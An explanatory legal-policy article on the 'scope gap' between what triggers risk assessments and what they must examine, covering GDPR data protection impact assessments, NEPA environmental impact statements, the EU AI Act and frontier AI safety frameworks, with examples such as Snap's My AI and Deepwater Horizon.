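# Gaps between what triggers an AI risk assessment and what it must examine

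## How a duty to assess risk is built

A duty to assess risk is a rule that requires an organisation to study the harm an activity might do, usually before the activity starts. An influential early example is the U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), as amended to 2025, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their larger projects. The European Union's 2016 *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) created a similar duty for risky uses of personal data, and its 2024 AI Act added several for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build the most capable AI models have also written assessment rules for themselves.

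Many of these rules are triggered by a broader range of harms than the assessor must then study. A rule may apply because an activity could hurt anyone, yet require findings only about the people whose data the organisation uses. The omission matters most for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass death or society-wide damage, because people cannot learn about those by waiting for them to happen.

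### From trigger to consequence

An assessment duty starts with a trigger, the condition that makes the assessment obligatory. Some triggers are predictions of harm. The GDPR, for example, requires an assessment where a use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. Other triggers are lists of uses, or measurable quantities such as the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Lists and quantities are easier to apply, because predicting harm requires a rough assessment before the full one. But when the trigger is a quantity, readers have to look in the lawmakers' stated reasons to learn which harm worried them.

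The next step is screening, which determines which activities get a full assessment. Under NEPA, agencies can exclude whole categories of project in advance. A project with no reasonably foreseeable significant effect, or with an effect of unknown significance, gets a document of at most 75 pages. Only a project with a foreseeable significant effect needs a full environmental impact statement (EIS). In deciding which document a project needs, an agency has to commission new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Canada's federal government screens by score instead. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire for every federal project that automates a decision about people, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.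 The score places the project on one of four levels. Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, which covers matters such as parole, requires outside peer review and yearly recertification.

The mandated content is what the assessor must examine once the duty applies. It may specify whose harm counts, how likely an effect has to be, or which technical properties of a product need checking. It is often a minimum, as in the GDPR, which lists four things that an assessment must contain "at least". A conscientious assessor can go further, but doing so costs money and isn't needed to meet the organisation's obligation.

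The assessor then decides whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place, is tolerable. The law may set the standard for this decision or leave it to the organisation. The decision covers only the harms that the assessment had to examine, so a project can be recorded as having a low residual risk even if it poses a large danger that nobody examined.

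The last part of the duty is its legal consequence. Under the GDPR, an organisation whose safeguards leave a high risk in place must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. If the plan would break the law, the authority has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can also use its enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, providers may not market a high-risk system in the EU until it has passed its assessment. NEPA has no equivalent, so an agency that has written a proper environmental impact statement may approve a damaging project anyway.

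### Four regimes

The GDPR's risk assessment is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The organisation that controls the data carries it out before processing begins and reviews it at least when the risk changes. Many AI systems process personal data, so the duty applies to them too.

The environmental impact statement (EIS) applies to US federal decisions, such as approving a railway. Congress has capped it at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and given agencies two years to finish it. Permitting rules may change again. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reported in November that the Senate had passed a bipartisan bill to speed up energy and infrastructure permits, but the bill had not yet become law.

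The AI Act contains two relevant duties. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies by their use or their role in a regulated product, must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many other systems, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models.

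In a frontier safety framework, an AI company sets out which severe risks it will test its most capable models for, which results would count as dangerous and how it would respond. The company largely chooses both what triggers an assessment and what the assessment must examine.

| Assessment | Trigger | Mandated content |
|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR) | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to natural persons | The processing and its purposes; its necessity and proportionality; risks to data subjects; safeguards |
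| EIS (NEPA) | A major federal action with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment | Reasonably foreseeable effects; unavoidable harm; feasible alternatives; short-term use against long-term productivity; irreversible commitments of federal resources |
| Conformity assessment (AI Act) | A listed use, such as hiring, credit or critical infrastructure, or a role in a regulated product | Data quality, transparency, human oversight, robustness and risk mitigation |
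| Systemic-risk assessment (AI Act) | A general-purpose model of the highest capability, which the Act presumes from training computation | Systemic risks at the level of the EU |
| Frontier safety framework | A point the company sets, typically a new model or a marked gain in capability | The severe risks the company has chosen to track |

The first row shows this kind of mismatch. Its trigger refers to natural persons, meaning any human being, while its content refers to data subjects, the people the data relate to.

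### The scope gap

Let T be the set of harms that can trigger an assessment, together with those that lawmakers gave as their reason for the trigger. Let M be the set of harms that the assessor must examine. The scope gap is what remains of T after the removal of everything in M:

G = T \ M

One way to measure the gap is to count the harms in it. A more informative way weights each harm by its expected loss, its probability p multiplied by the size of the loss L. The share of expected loss that the assessor examines is then

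(sum of p × L over harms in both T and M) ÷ (sum of p × L over all harms in T)

A scope gap is easy to confuse with three other failures, which need different repairs. One is a trigger that misses dangerous activities. A company that trains a model only on the protein sequences of viruses handles no personal data, so it does not have to carry out a DPIA, and requiring DPIAs to cover more would not help. NEPA shows how this failure can overlap with a scope gap. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears in both columns of the table, so a disaster too remote to meet that test does not trigger a statement, and an agency writing a statement for other reasons can leave it out. The disaster still belongs to T, because Congress listed preventing damage to the "environment and biosphere" as a purpose of the Act.

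An assessment can also fail because the assessor examined a required harm but got it wrong, through poor data, haste or wishful thinking. Auditors and better methods can help with that, but they cannot help with a harm the rule never required the assessor to examine, and an auditor who checks the document against the rule will find it complete.

Finally, nobody has to act on some assessments. In May 2025, the US Supreme Court decided a case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin by 8–0. It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). An agency may weigh the environmental consequences as it reasonably sees fit under its other legal duties. The Court also held that the agency did not have to consider the effects of certain separate upstream and downstream projects (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County,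 Colorado*).

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company wants an AI system to run part of its network. A rule requires the company to assess the risks because such systems could disrupt essential services or harm customers, but the assessment only has to examine customers' bills and records.

| Harm | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Must the company examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
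| Wrong bills | 10% | €10m | €1m | Yes |
| Leaked customer records | 5% | €20m | €1m | Yes |
| Regional blackout | 0.5% | €400m | €2m | No |
| Collapse of the national grid | 0.01% | €100bn | €10m | No |

The company examines two of the four harms, but those two account for only €2m of the €14m in expected losses, or 14%.

Suppose a second expert puts the chance of a national collapse at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The expected loss from a collapse falls to €100,000, the total falls to €4.1m, and the share that the company examines rises to 49%, although neither the rule nor the company's document has changed. If a third expert puts the chance at one in a thousand, the share falls to about 2%.

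So the size of the gap depends on a disputed number that the company has no duty to estimate. Adding the national collapse to the mandated content would bring in 71% of the expected loss if the first expert is right, but only about 2% if the second is right. In the second case, a lawmaker could reasonably spare the company the expense. Expected loss can also understate how bad a catastrophe is, because it treats one loss of €100bn as equal to ten thousand losses of €10m, although a country might absorb the small losses over the years and never recover from the large one.

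### Why lawmakers choose impact assessments

*Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article by Kaminski, collects the arguments that explain why the tool is popular despite these weaknesses. Most start from the difficulty of suing after harm has occurred. AI systems are opaque, so a victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm. The programmer may not have foreseen it, and expert witnesses are expensive. Some harms stay latent for years or are spread thinly over many people. Regulation in advance avoids much of the argument about fault. It can also draw on what the developer knows and change a design before anyone gets hurt.

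The impact assessment is one of the gentlest ways to regulate in advance. Kaminski compared the GDPR, the 2021 draft of the AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST and two proposed American bills, and found no true licensing regime in any of them. The two that came closest were a Washington State bill, which would have made public agencies get a state official's approval for their assessments, and the draft AI Act, which required outside inspection of AI systems in products where physical safety was at stake. But the draft let many other providers certify themselves, and Kaminski calls its conformity assessment 'licensing "ultra-lite"'.

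According to the same article, such tools tend to leave out, among other things, whether to use the technology at all. They mostly start from the assumption that people will use it and direct the assessor towards fixing it, an approach the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". NEPA is a partial exception because it requires an agency to compare its project with feasible alternatives, including not going ahead.

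Risk assessments also tend to leave out harms that are hard to measure. If risk is probability times loss, a harm without an agreed probability or price has no obvious place in the calculation. Kaminski cites a case from the work of legal scholar Daniel Farber, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. In the invented example, that would mean deleting the bottom row of the table because the experts disagreed about it.

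Risk assessments can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Complex systems, in which one failure can feed another, tend to produce many tiny events and a few enormous ones. Past experience consists almost entirely of the tiny ones, so it is a poor guide to the enormous ones. Kaminski grants that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against wide-scale catastrophe. But someone has to identify and measure the catastrophe first. Lawsuits can correct a rule over time, as courts deal with harms that its drafters overlooked. Most AI assessment schemes lack that feedback, and for the largest harms it would come too late.

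The regimes also differ in what their assessments are for, which probably explains some of the narrowness. Kaminski traces impact assessments to three sources. The EIS is a tool of public accountability, meant to inform debate about a project before it begins. The EU's assessments come from licensing, with the organisation's own analysis largely replacing a regulator's approval. NIST's framework comes from companies' internal risk management, where publicity can do harm because managers may write less candidly about dangers if they expect outsiders to read the result. A document meant to inform the public can discuss harms that nobody knows how to fix, but a check that decides whether a product may go on sale needs requirements that a provider can pass or fail, and it is hard to write such a requirement for a risk like societal collapse.

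## Whose harm counts: data protection impact assessments under the GDPR

The mismatch between "natural persons" and "data subjects" comes from Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The article sets out both when an organisation must carry out a DPIA and what the document must contain, and it describes what is at stake in three different ways.

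Article 35(1) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out a DPIA when a planned type of processing is likely to create a high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons. The same sentence then calls the DPIA an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", which is a much narrower subject. If a hospital leaks a patient's records, it has failed to protect personal data, but if the patient then loses a job, the harm goes well beyond data protection. Article 35(7)(c) requires the DPIA to assess risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, which covers many kinds of harm but only to the people whose data are processed.

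### When a DPIA is due

Article 35(3) names three cases that always need a DPIA:

- a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, political opinions or criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

The list isn't exhaustive. For everything else, controllers can turn to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The Working Party was the EU's board of national data protection regulators until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. Its guidelines give nine signs of a high risk:

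- evaluating or scoring people, for example by building marketing profiles from their visits to a website
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data, which can include emails, diaries and location data
- processing on a large scale
- combining datasets in ways that people would not reasonably expect
- data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
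- new technology, or a new use of technology
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

Processing that shows two signs of high risk usually needs a DPIA, and sometimes one sign is enough. A hospital's patient-record system shows three and needs a DPIA. An online magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers shows only one, scale, and probably doesn't. A controller may decide that its processing is not high-risk even though it matches the signs, but it should record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer. National regulators publish lists of processing that always needs a DPIA, and may publish lists of processing that never does.

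The guidelines explain eight of the nine signs by reference to data subjects. The exception is new technology, which counts partly because its "personal and social consequences" may be unknown. The scope gap is clearest here, since a controller may owe a DPIA because a technology's effects on society are unknown, yet meet the duty by studying only its effects on data subjects. For the other eight signs, the gap is smaller than the words "natural persons" suggest, because most of the people whose exposure triggers the assessment are also people it must cover.

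### When the risk stays high

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority if the risk is still high after the controller's safeguards. The controller itself judges whether it is. In the Working Party's example of personal data stored on laptops, the controller can go ahead without consulting the authority if disk encryption, access controls and secure backups reduce the risk enough. Unacceptable residual risks include a leak that could threaten data subjects' lives, jobs or finances.

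The residual risk reflects only the harms that the controller has assessed, so a harm left out of the assessment cannot trigger the regulator's involvement, however large it is.

A controller that skips a required DPIA, carries it out incorrectly or fails to consult the authority when it should can face a fine of up to €10m or, for a company, up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Kloza, D’hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, give several examples of enforcement. Two Belgian airports were fined in 2022 for inadequate DPIAs. The same year, the Dutch authority used a parallel law on police data to fine the national police for sending camera cars around Rotterdam to check on social distancing without doing an assessment first.

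### Data subjects or everyone?

Read narrowly, Article 35(7)(c) requires the controller to assess risks only to data subjects. Kloza and his co-authors, lawyers and legal scholars in Belgium, take this view. They argue that risk in the GDPR concerns only consequences for data subjects, so the law doesn't protect social groups or people who cannot yet be identified from the data. In their view, the GDPR also doesn't cover damage to elections, public health, the economy or the environment, though other laws may deal with some of it. The Working Party also described the DPIA as a tool for managing risks to data subjects' rights, from the data subjects' perspective.

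A broad reading would include anyone whom the processing might harm. Its best support is the end of Article 35(7)(c), which mentions "the rights and freedoms of data subjects referred to in paragraph 1". Paragraph 1 mentions natural persons, not data subjects, so perhaps the drafters used the terms interchangeably and meant the wider one. But if the terms are interchangeable, "natural persons" in the trigger could just as well mean data subjects. Kloza and colleagues remark in a footnote that the GDPR's terminology seems inconsistent on this point.

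The broad reading has firmer support in Article 35(7)(d), which requires the controller to describe its safeguards, taking into account the interests of data subjects "and other persons concerned". The controller must therefore consider other people in a DPIA, but only when choosing safeguards. For example, if a shop decides to delete its camera footage after a day instead of a month, this protects the customers on film but might destroy evidence that a crime victim needs, and the shop should take that into account. This falls well short of a duty to look for every risk to every outsider, because the safeguards in (d) are meant to address the risks that the controller has assessed under (c).

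Article 35(7) lists what an assessment must contain "at least", so a controller may examine more, but a regulator would struggle to fault one that covered only the listed items.

Two other passages widen the kinds of harm that count, but do not clearly widen the group of people whose harm counts. Recital 75, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, covers physical, material and non-material damage, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the rights at stake are primarily privacy and data protection, but may also include liberty, freedom of speech, thought and movement, and protection from discrimination. Kloza and colleagues go further and include all fundamental rights. A DPIA is therefore more than a check on data security, although the end of Article 35(1) may suggest otherwise.

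| Reading | What the controller must assess | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection only | Whether the data stay secure, accurate and lawfully used | Discrimination, lost jobs, physical danger |
| All rights of data subjects | Any harm the processing may do to the people in the data | Harm to other people, to groups and to institutions |
| All rights of all people | Any harm the processing of personal data may do to anyone | Harm that does not depend on personal data |

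The middle reading fits the text and the guidance best, and it can cover even catastrophic harm. Suppose a government plans a national register of its citizens' religions. A hostile regime could seize the register and use it to find and kill the members of a minority. The DPIA has to cover this risk of mass death because everyone on the register is a data subject.

There are also practical reasons to limit the assessment to data subjects. A controller knows roughly who they are, and Article 35(9) requires it to seek their views where appropriate, which would be difficult with an open-ended group of outsiders. The GDPR also applies to small businesses, few of which could trace harm to anyone, anywhere. The scope is already generous compared with ordinary corporate practice. The Working Party points out that risk management in fields such as information security focuses on the organisation,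 whereas a DPIA must take the perspective of the people whose data the organisation holds.

### The 2026 template

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted in draft on 10 March, turns these requirements into a form. It begins with tick boxes for the reason the DPIA is due, including the three cases in Article 35(3) and the nine signs of high risk. The next field covers the scope of the assessment, where the controller states "what has been left out of the assessment and why".

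That field could help anyone looking for a scope gap. If a company had considered misuse of its AI model and decided that a DPIA was the wrong place to examine it, the company could say so there, and a regulator would at least know that the DPIA did not cover misuse. But the company could also write that it had covered only risks to data subjects because Article 35 requires nothing else, and that answer would be fully acceptable.

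The form covers risks in two places. Section 3.1 is for threats that exist even if the system works as designed, such as the controller keeping data for too long. Section 4.1 is for accidents, attacks and other abnormal events, and the controller must identify at least the threats that could lead to illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data or the disappearance of data. In both sections, the consequences column is headed "Impact on data subjects' rights and freedoms", or nearly the same words.

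The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm data subjects' rights and freedoms. Its examples are linking data, identifying people, inaccuracy and disclosure. The controller usually multiplies likelihood by severity, often on scales of two to five levels, and then adjusts the result for factors such as how many people are involved or how vulnerable they are.

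Under a footnote in both documents, a controller may have to treat a very severe risk as unacceptable even if it is very unlikely. This helps to correct the way that multiplying severity by likelihood can understate a catastrophe. But the footnote refers to consequences "for data subjects", so it makes the assessment stricter about extreme harms without extending it to other people.

Section 3.3 is less balanced. It requires the controller to decide whether the processing is proportionate by comparing its advantages with its impact on data subjects. The advantages may include benefits to the data subject "and collectively", and the explainer adds benefits to the controller's organisation, but the form has no matching entry for collective harm. A company training an AI model could therefore count faster medical research as a benefit to everyone without having to weigh the possibility that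 the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The EDPB (2026) invited comments on the draft form until 9 June and was then to finalise it. National authorities would then adopt the final version as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it. No final version seems to have been published by early December 2026.

In one response, d.pia.lab (2026), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, welcomed the draft and its focus on data subjects' perspective, but warned against letting DPIAs become a mere compliance exercise. It recommended more usable criteria for severity, likelihood and acceptable risk, a clearer distinction between judging proportionality and assessing risk, and greater involvement of data subjects. It also called for public repositories of DPIA results. A controller doesn't currently have to publish its DPIA, so outsiders usually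 can't find out what the assessment left out.

The group's most relevant recommendation is to coordinate DPIAs more closely with other assessments, including those under the AI Act, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out. Coordination could show whether a harm missing from one assessment appears in another, but it would not by itself make a DPIA cover the people it leaves out.

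### How assessors find the risks

Even within its scope, a DPIA can only deal with harms that someone has thought of. Kloza and colleagues complain that many assessors work ad hoc, describe risks too vaguely, or confuse an event, such as a leak, with its consequences. They add that poor-quality free templates make this worse because people simply tick the boxes.

They propose a two-phase method. Assessors first work downwards from a typology of harms, preferably in a group with varied expertise. For individuals, the categories include physical, psychological and reputational harm, financial loss, discrimination and loss of autonomy. This phase can turn up new dangers, but the categories are abstract, and people tend to rely on the examples that come most easily to mind. In the second phase, assessors therefore search a shared database of known harms, tagged by features such as the kind of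 data, the technology and the people affected. Regulators, courts and companies would supply the entries, and the public could too. The authors also recommend dystopian fiction as a source, including *Frankenstein* and the television series *Black Mirror*.

The paper's sample entry comes from a case at the EU's Court of Justice about public registers of company owners. The fear is that criminals could use the register to kidnap an owner and "his family" during a stay in Africa. The entry lists both business owners and their family members as people affected. The relatives might not appear in the register, so the example includes people who may not be data subjects, even though the paper defines risk by reference to data subjects. Presumably they are included because it would be odd to assess the kidnapping of a business owner and ignore the family kidnapped with him.

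The typology also has a branch for harm to society, including damage to democracy, public health and the environment. The authors consider these harms outside the GDPR's scope, but suggest that assessors might include them anyway, for ethical reasons or to save work where another law requires a wider assessment.

They also argue that identifying risks is an obligation of means. The controller must make a reasonable effort, proportionate to the processing, but it isn't liable merely because its assessment missed something that later happened. This seems fair, since no assessor can foresee everything. For rare and unprecedented harms, however, much depends on what counts as a reasonable effort, and regulators have little past experience to judge that by.

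### Training a model on scraped text

A company that collects a large part of the public web to train a general-purpose AI model should expect to need a DPIA. The processing is large-scale, uses new technology and combines many sources. The text contains names, biographies, forum arguments and a good deal of sensitive data about people's health and politics. One of the Working Party's examples is gathering public social media data to build profiles, which differs from training a model but shows four of the nine signs.

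Some harms are easy to record in the assessment. The model may disclose personal data by memorising a passage and later repeating someone's address or diagnosis. It may also produce inaccurate data, such as an invented criminal record for a real person, which can damage that person's reputation or lead to a lost job. The company has to estimate how likely and how severe these harms are, and describe its safeguards, such as removing sensitive data before training or filtering the model's answers.

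Other organisations will do some of the assessing. If an employer uses the model to rank job applicants, the employer has its own processing to assess, and the applicants are its data subjects. The Working Party allows a product's maker to prepare a DPIA that informs its customers' assessments, but each customer remains responsible for its own DPIA.

Harms from misuse are harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster uses the model to imitate the writing style of someone whose posts were in the training text, and cheats that person's grandmother out of her savings. None of the grandmother's data went into the model. On the narrow reading, the DPIA covers the harm to the grandchild, whose identity the fraudster abused, but not the grandmother's loss. On the broad reading, it covers both, because training on the grandchild's posts helped cause the loss.

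Suppose an attacker uses the model's programming skill to shut down a hospital and a patient dies. The patient was not in the training text either. The broad reading probably fails here too, because the model learned to program from code and manuals. If the company had removed all personal data before training, the grandmother would have been safer, but the patient would have been in just as much danger, so it is hard to say that processing personal data caused the death. The same applies to a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

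| Harm | Covered if only data subjects count? | Covered if everyone counts? |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a person's address from the training text | Yes | Yes |
| The model makes a false accusation against a named person | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster imitates a person in the training text and robs a relative | Only the harm to the person imitated | Yes, for both |
| An attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital | No | Probably not |
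| Someone uses the model to help make a pathogen | No | Probably not |

There has to be a sufficient link between the processing and the harm, as Kloza and colleagues point out. A model trained on much of the web has data on hundreds of millions of people, so many victims of a pandemic would be data subjects, but the pathogen would kill them whether or not the company had ever processed their names. A regulator could perhaps argue that training is a single, indivisible operation, so that everything the model makes possible results from it. Article 35 doesn't expressly rule this out, but it would put a data protection authority in charge of assessing biological weapons just because the training text contained some names.

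So the DPIA leaves the largest dangers of such a model unexamined. Replacing "data subjects" with "natural persons" in Article 35(7)(c) would help people like the grandmother, but it would still leave out most of the catastrophic cases because the GDPR is a law about personal data. Whether other laws cover those cases is a separate question.

### The Snap case

In early 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. That October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU, issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally found that Snap's DPIA from before the launch did not adequately cover the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised the DPIA, and in May 2024 the ICO closed its investigation, satisfied that the company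 had now assessed the risks properly and put suitable safeguards in place.

The case is evidence that a regulator can make a company improve a weak DPIA. But the children were Snapchat users, and therefore data subjects, so the law already required Snap to examine the harm to them. In the first section's terms, the ICO was dealing with a poor assessment rather than a scope gap.

### The proposed amendments

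The European Commission proposed changes to the rules on DPIAs in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, from the digital rights network EDRi, shows them alongside the current text. The EDPB would draft one EU-wide list of processing that needs a DPIA and another of processing that does not, along with a common template and method. It would have nine months to submit these to the Commission, which would then review and adopt them. The existing national lists would remain valid until the new ones were adopted.

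These amendments would revise Article 35(4) to (6) and add some new paragraphs. They leave the trigger in 35(1) and the mandated content in 35(7) alone, so they would not change whose harm counts. In practice, though, they might entrench the narrow reading. If the Commission adopted something like the EDPB's draft as the common template, controllers across the EU would fill in a form with columns for data subjects only. EDRi supports more consistent DPIAs but wants the regulators to keep control of the lists, because giving the decision to the Commission could politicise technical judgements about risk.

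The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. White doesn't mention the DPIA amendments, but the definition matters for them too. Under the Commission's version, information would not have been personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. People the company couldn't identify would no longer have been its data subjects, so its DPIA could have ignored them.

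The Council did accept the idea of a special provision on AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the provision would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, when they process personal data to develop or run an AI system. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed. Under Article 35(7)(a), a company that relies on such an interest must describe that interest in its DPIA.

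None of this is law yet, and the 2016 wording of Article 35 continues to apply until the Council, the Parliament and the Commission reach a deal. Their negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position, which Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects in February 2027.

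## How likely a harm must be: worst cases in US environmental impact statements

NEPA covers effects on the "human environment", so a federal agency can't ignore people merely because it holds no data on them. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is more likely to leave out a harm because it seems too improbable than because of whom it affects. From 1978, the government told agencies with incomplete information to analyse the worst case. From 1986, it told them to analyse an unlikely catastrophe only if credible science supported the analysis. Since 2025, it has had no general rule on the subject.

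### From exclusion to full statement

NEPA's original trigger is broad, requiring agencies to prepare a statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (Aagaard, 2012) explains that a private project, such as an oil company's well, can count as a federal action if it needs federal approval.

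The Council on Environmental Quality is the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) describes three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of project that an agency has found, after public comment, not to have significant effects normally. A project of that type needs no further study unless there are "extraordinary circumstances".
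- An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether a project's effects could be significant. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to prepare an EIS.
- An EIS starts as a draft for public comment. The agency then publishes a final version that answers the comments, followed by a record of its decision.

An agency can drop an unlikely disaster from consideration at any of these levels. It may exclude a type of project because such projects normally go well. In an assessment, it may find the disaster too improbable to be significant, and in an EIS it may leave out effects that aren't reasonably foreseeable.

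NEPA doesn't set a probability below which an agency can ignore a harm, so courts have had to decide. Tsuda, in *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021), reads their decisions as settling on a rule of expected impact, under which the agency multiplies each possible effect by its probability, adds up the results and asks whether the total is significant. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a rule on trucking radioactive material through cities. The Department of Transportation had estimated that an accident serious enough to cause early deaths would happen about once in a thousand years, and a catastrophic accident in a city once in 300 million years.

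Courts apply the rule loosely. In 2004 a court allowed the Navy to upgrade a missile base without studying the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. Navy studies had put the chance between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, and the court called it "infinitesimal" without multiplying it by the damage a detonation would do. But in 1989 another court faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for treating severe accidents as a generic issue when it licensed a plant near Philadelphia, because the same accident is a bigger risk near a large city. In 2006 a court held that the Commission couldn't leave out a terrorist attack on a storage site for spent nuclear fuel in California by labelling the risk "unquantifiable".

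In 1980, a court gave an odder reason for allowing an environmental impact statement to leave out a catastrophe. The Army Corps of Engineers had not discussed what would happen if its planned dam in Sonoma County, California, failed completely. The court held that describing the results would "serve no useful purpose" because everyone knew they would be catastrophic. But people downstream might have wanted to know how far the water would reach and how long they would have to escape.

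### The worst-case rule and its replacement

The Council's 1978 regulations contained a procedure for projects whose effects were poorly understood. Fogleman, in *Worst Case Analyses* (1987), sets out the steps:

1. The agency had to disclose any scientific uncertainty or gap in the information about significant harm.
2. If the missing information was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost of getting it wasn't exorbitant, the agency had to get it and include it.
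3. If the cost was exorbitant, or the science didn't yet exist, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the severity and risk of the possible harm.
4. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis in the EIS and indicate how probable the worst case was.

The rule therefore applied to gaps in knowledge, and an agency that thought it understood a project's effects had no worst case to write.

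Fogleman gives an example of how the rule could work. The Army Corps of Engineers proposed an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, where a tanker might lose its whole cargo. The Corps could model such a spill for only the first 24 hours. An appeals court still ordered a worst-case analysis. The analysis would go beyond what was known for certain, but the court said the Corps could base it on the 24-hour model and existing data about the bay's tides and currents.

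Other rulings were less popular. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the rule to forest spraying with herbicides that might or might not cause cancer. In 1985 the Council proposed dropping the rule, complaining that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'". Businesses and most of the federal agencies that commented supported a change, while environmental groups opposed it.

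The replacement, adopted in 1986, still required agencies to disclose missing information and explain why it mattered. They then had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. These duties applied only to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which the regulation defined to include low-probability catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was "not based on pure conjecture" and was "within the rule of reason".

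This wording sets no minimum probability. It requires evidence for "the analysis of the impacts", and an agency can know a good deal about what an oil spill does to a marsh without knowing how often large spills happen, so on a fair reading many rare disasters stayed in scope. But the agency decides what is credible. Fogleman points out that an agency that doesn't believe the evidence for a danger can comply by disclosing that information is missing and explaining why it would be relevant. Doubt about the evidence, which was a reason to analyse the worst case under the old rule, could therefore be a reason not to under the new one.

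Fogleman thought that precedent in at least two federal circuits still required worst-case analyses regardless of the 1986 regulation. But the Supreme Court later held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the regulation was permissible and that NEPA itself doesn't always require a worst-case analysis. The case concerned a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State and, among other things, its effect on a herd of mule deer.

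### The position since 2023

In 2023 Congress added the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to NEPA itself, both in the trigger for an impact statement and in its required contents, but didn't define the phrase. Only the Council's regulations said that it could include a low-probability catastrophe.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing those regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the Council made it final in January 2026. Each agency now relies on the statute, the case law and its own procedures. An agency may still read "reasonably foreseeable" as the 1986 regulation did, and a court might find that reading persuasive, but no government-wide rule requires it, and Congress hadn't enacted such a requirement as of early December 2026. In its 2025 ruling on the Utah railway, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies about what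 a statement should cover.

So an agency that wants to leave a remote catastrophe out of its environmental impact statement is in a stronger legal position than at any time since 1978. It is too early to say how many agencies will do so.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. It had been working on BP's Macondo well, in almost 5,000 feet of water. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers stopped the flow in July, although a federal court later put the figure at 4 million.

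In one of its 2007 reviews of drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, estimated that the most likely size of a large spill was 4,600 barrels. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill was roughly a thousand times bigger. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the estimate wasn't for the worst case and may have been a reasonable summary of past spills. But it was little use as a guide to what a deepwater blowout could do.

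The agency prepared neither an environmental assessment nor an EIS for the well itself. It approved BP's exploration plan in 2009 under a categorical exclusion. In the plan, quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *A Great Case for Worst Case Analysis*, BP called an accidental spill "unlikely" and expected "no significant adverse impacts", citing the 48 miles to shore and its ability to respond.

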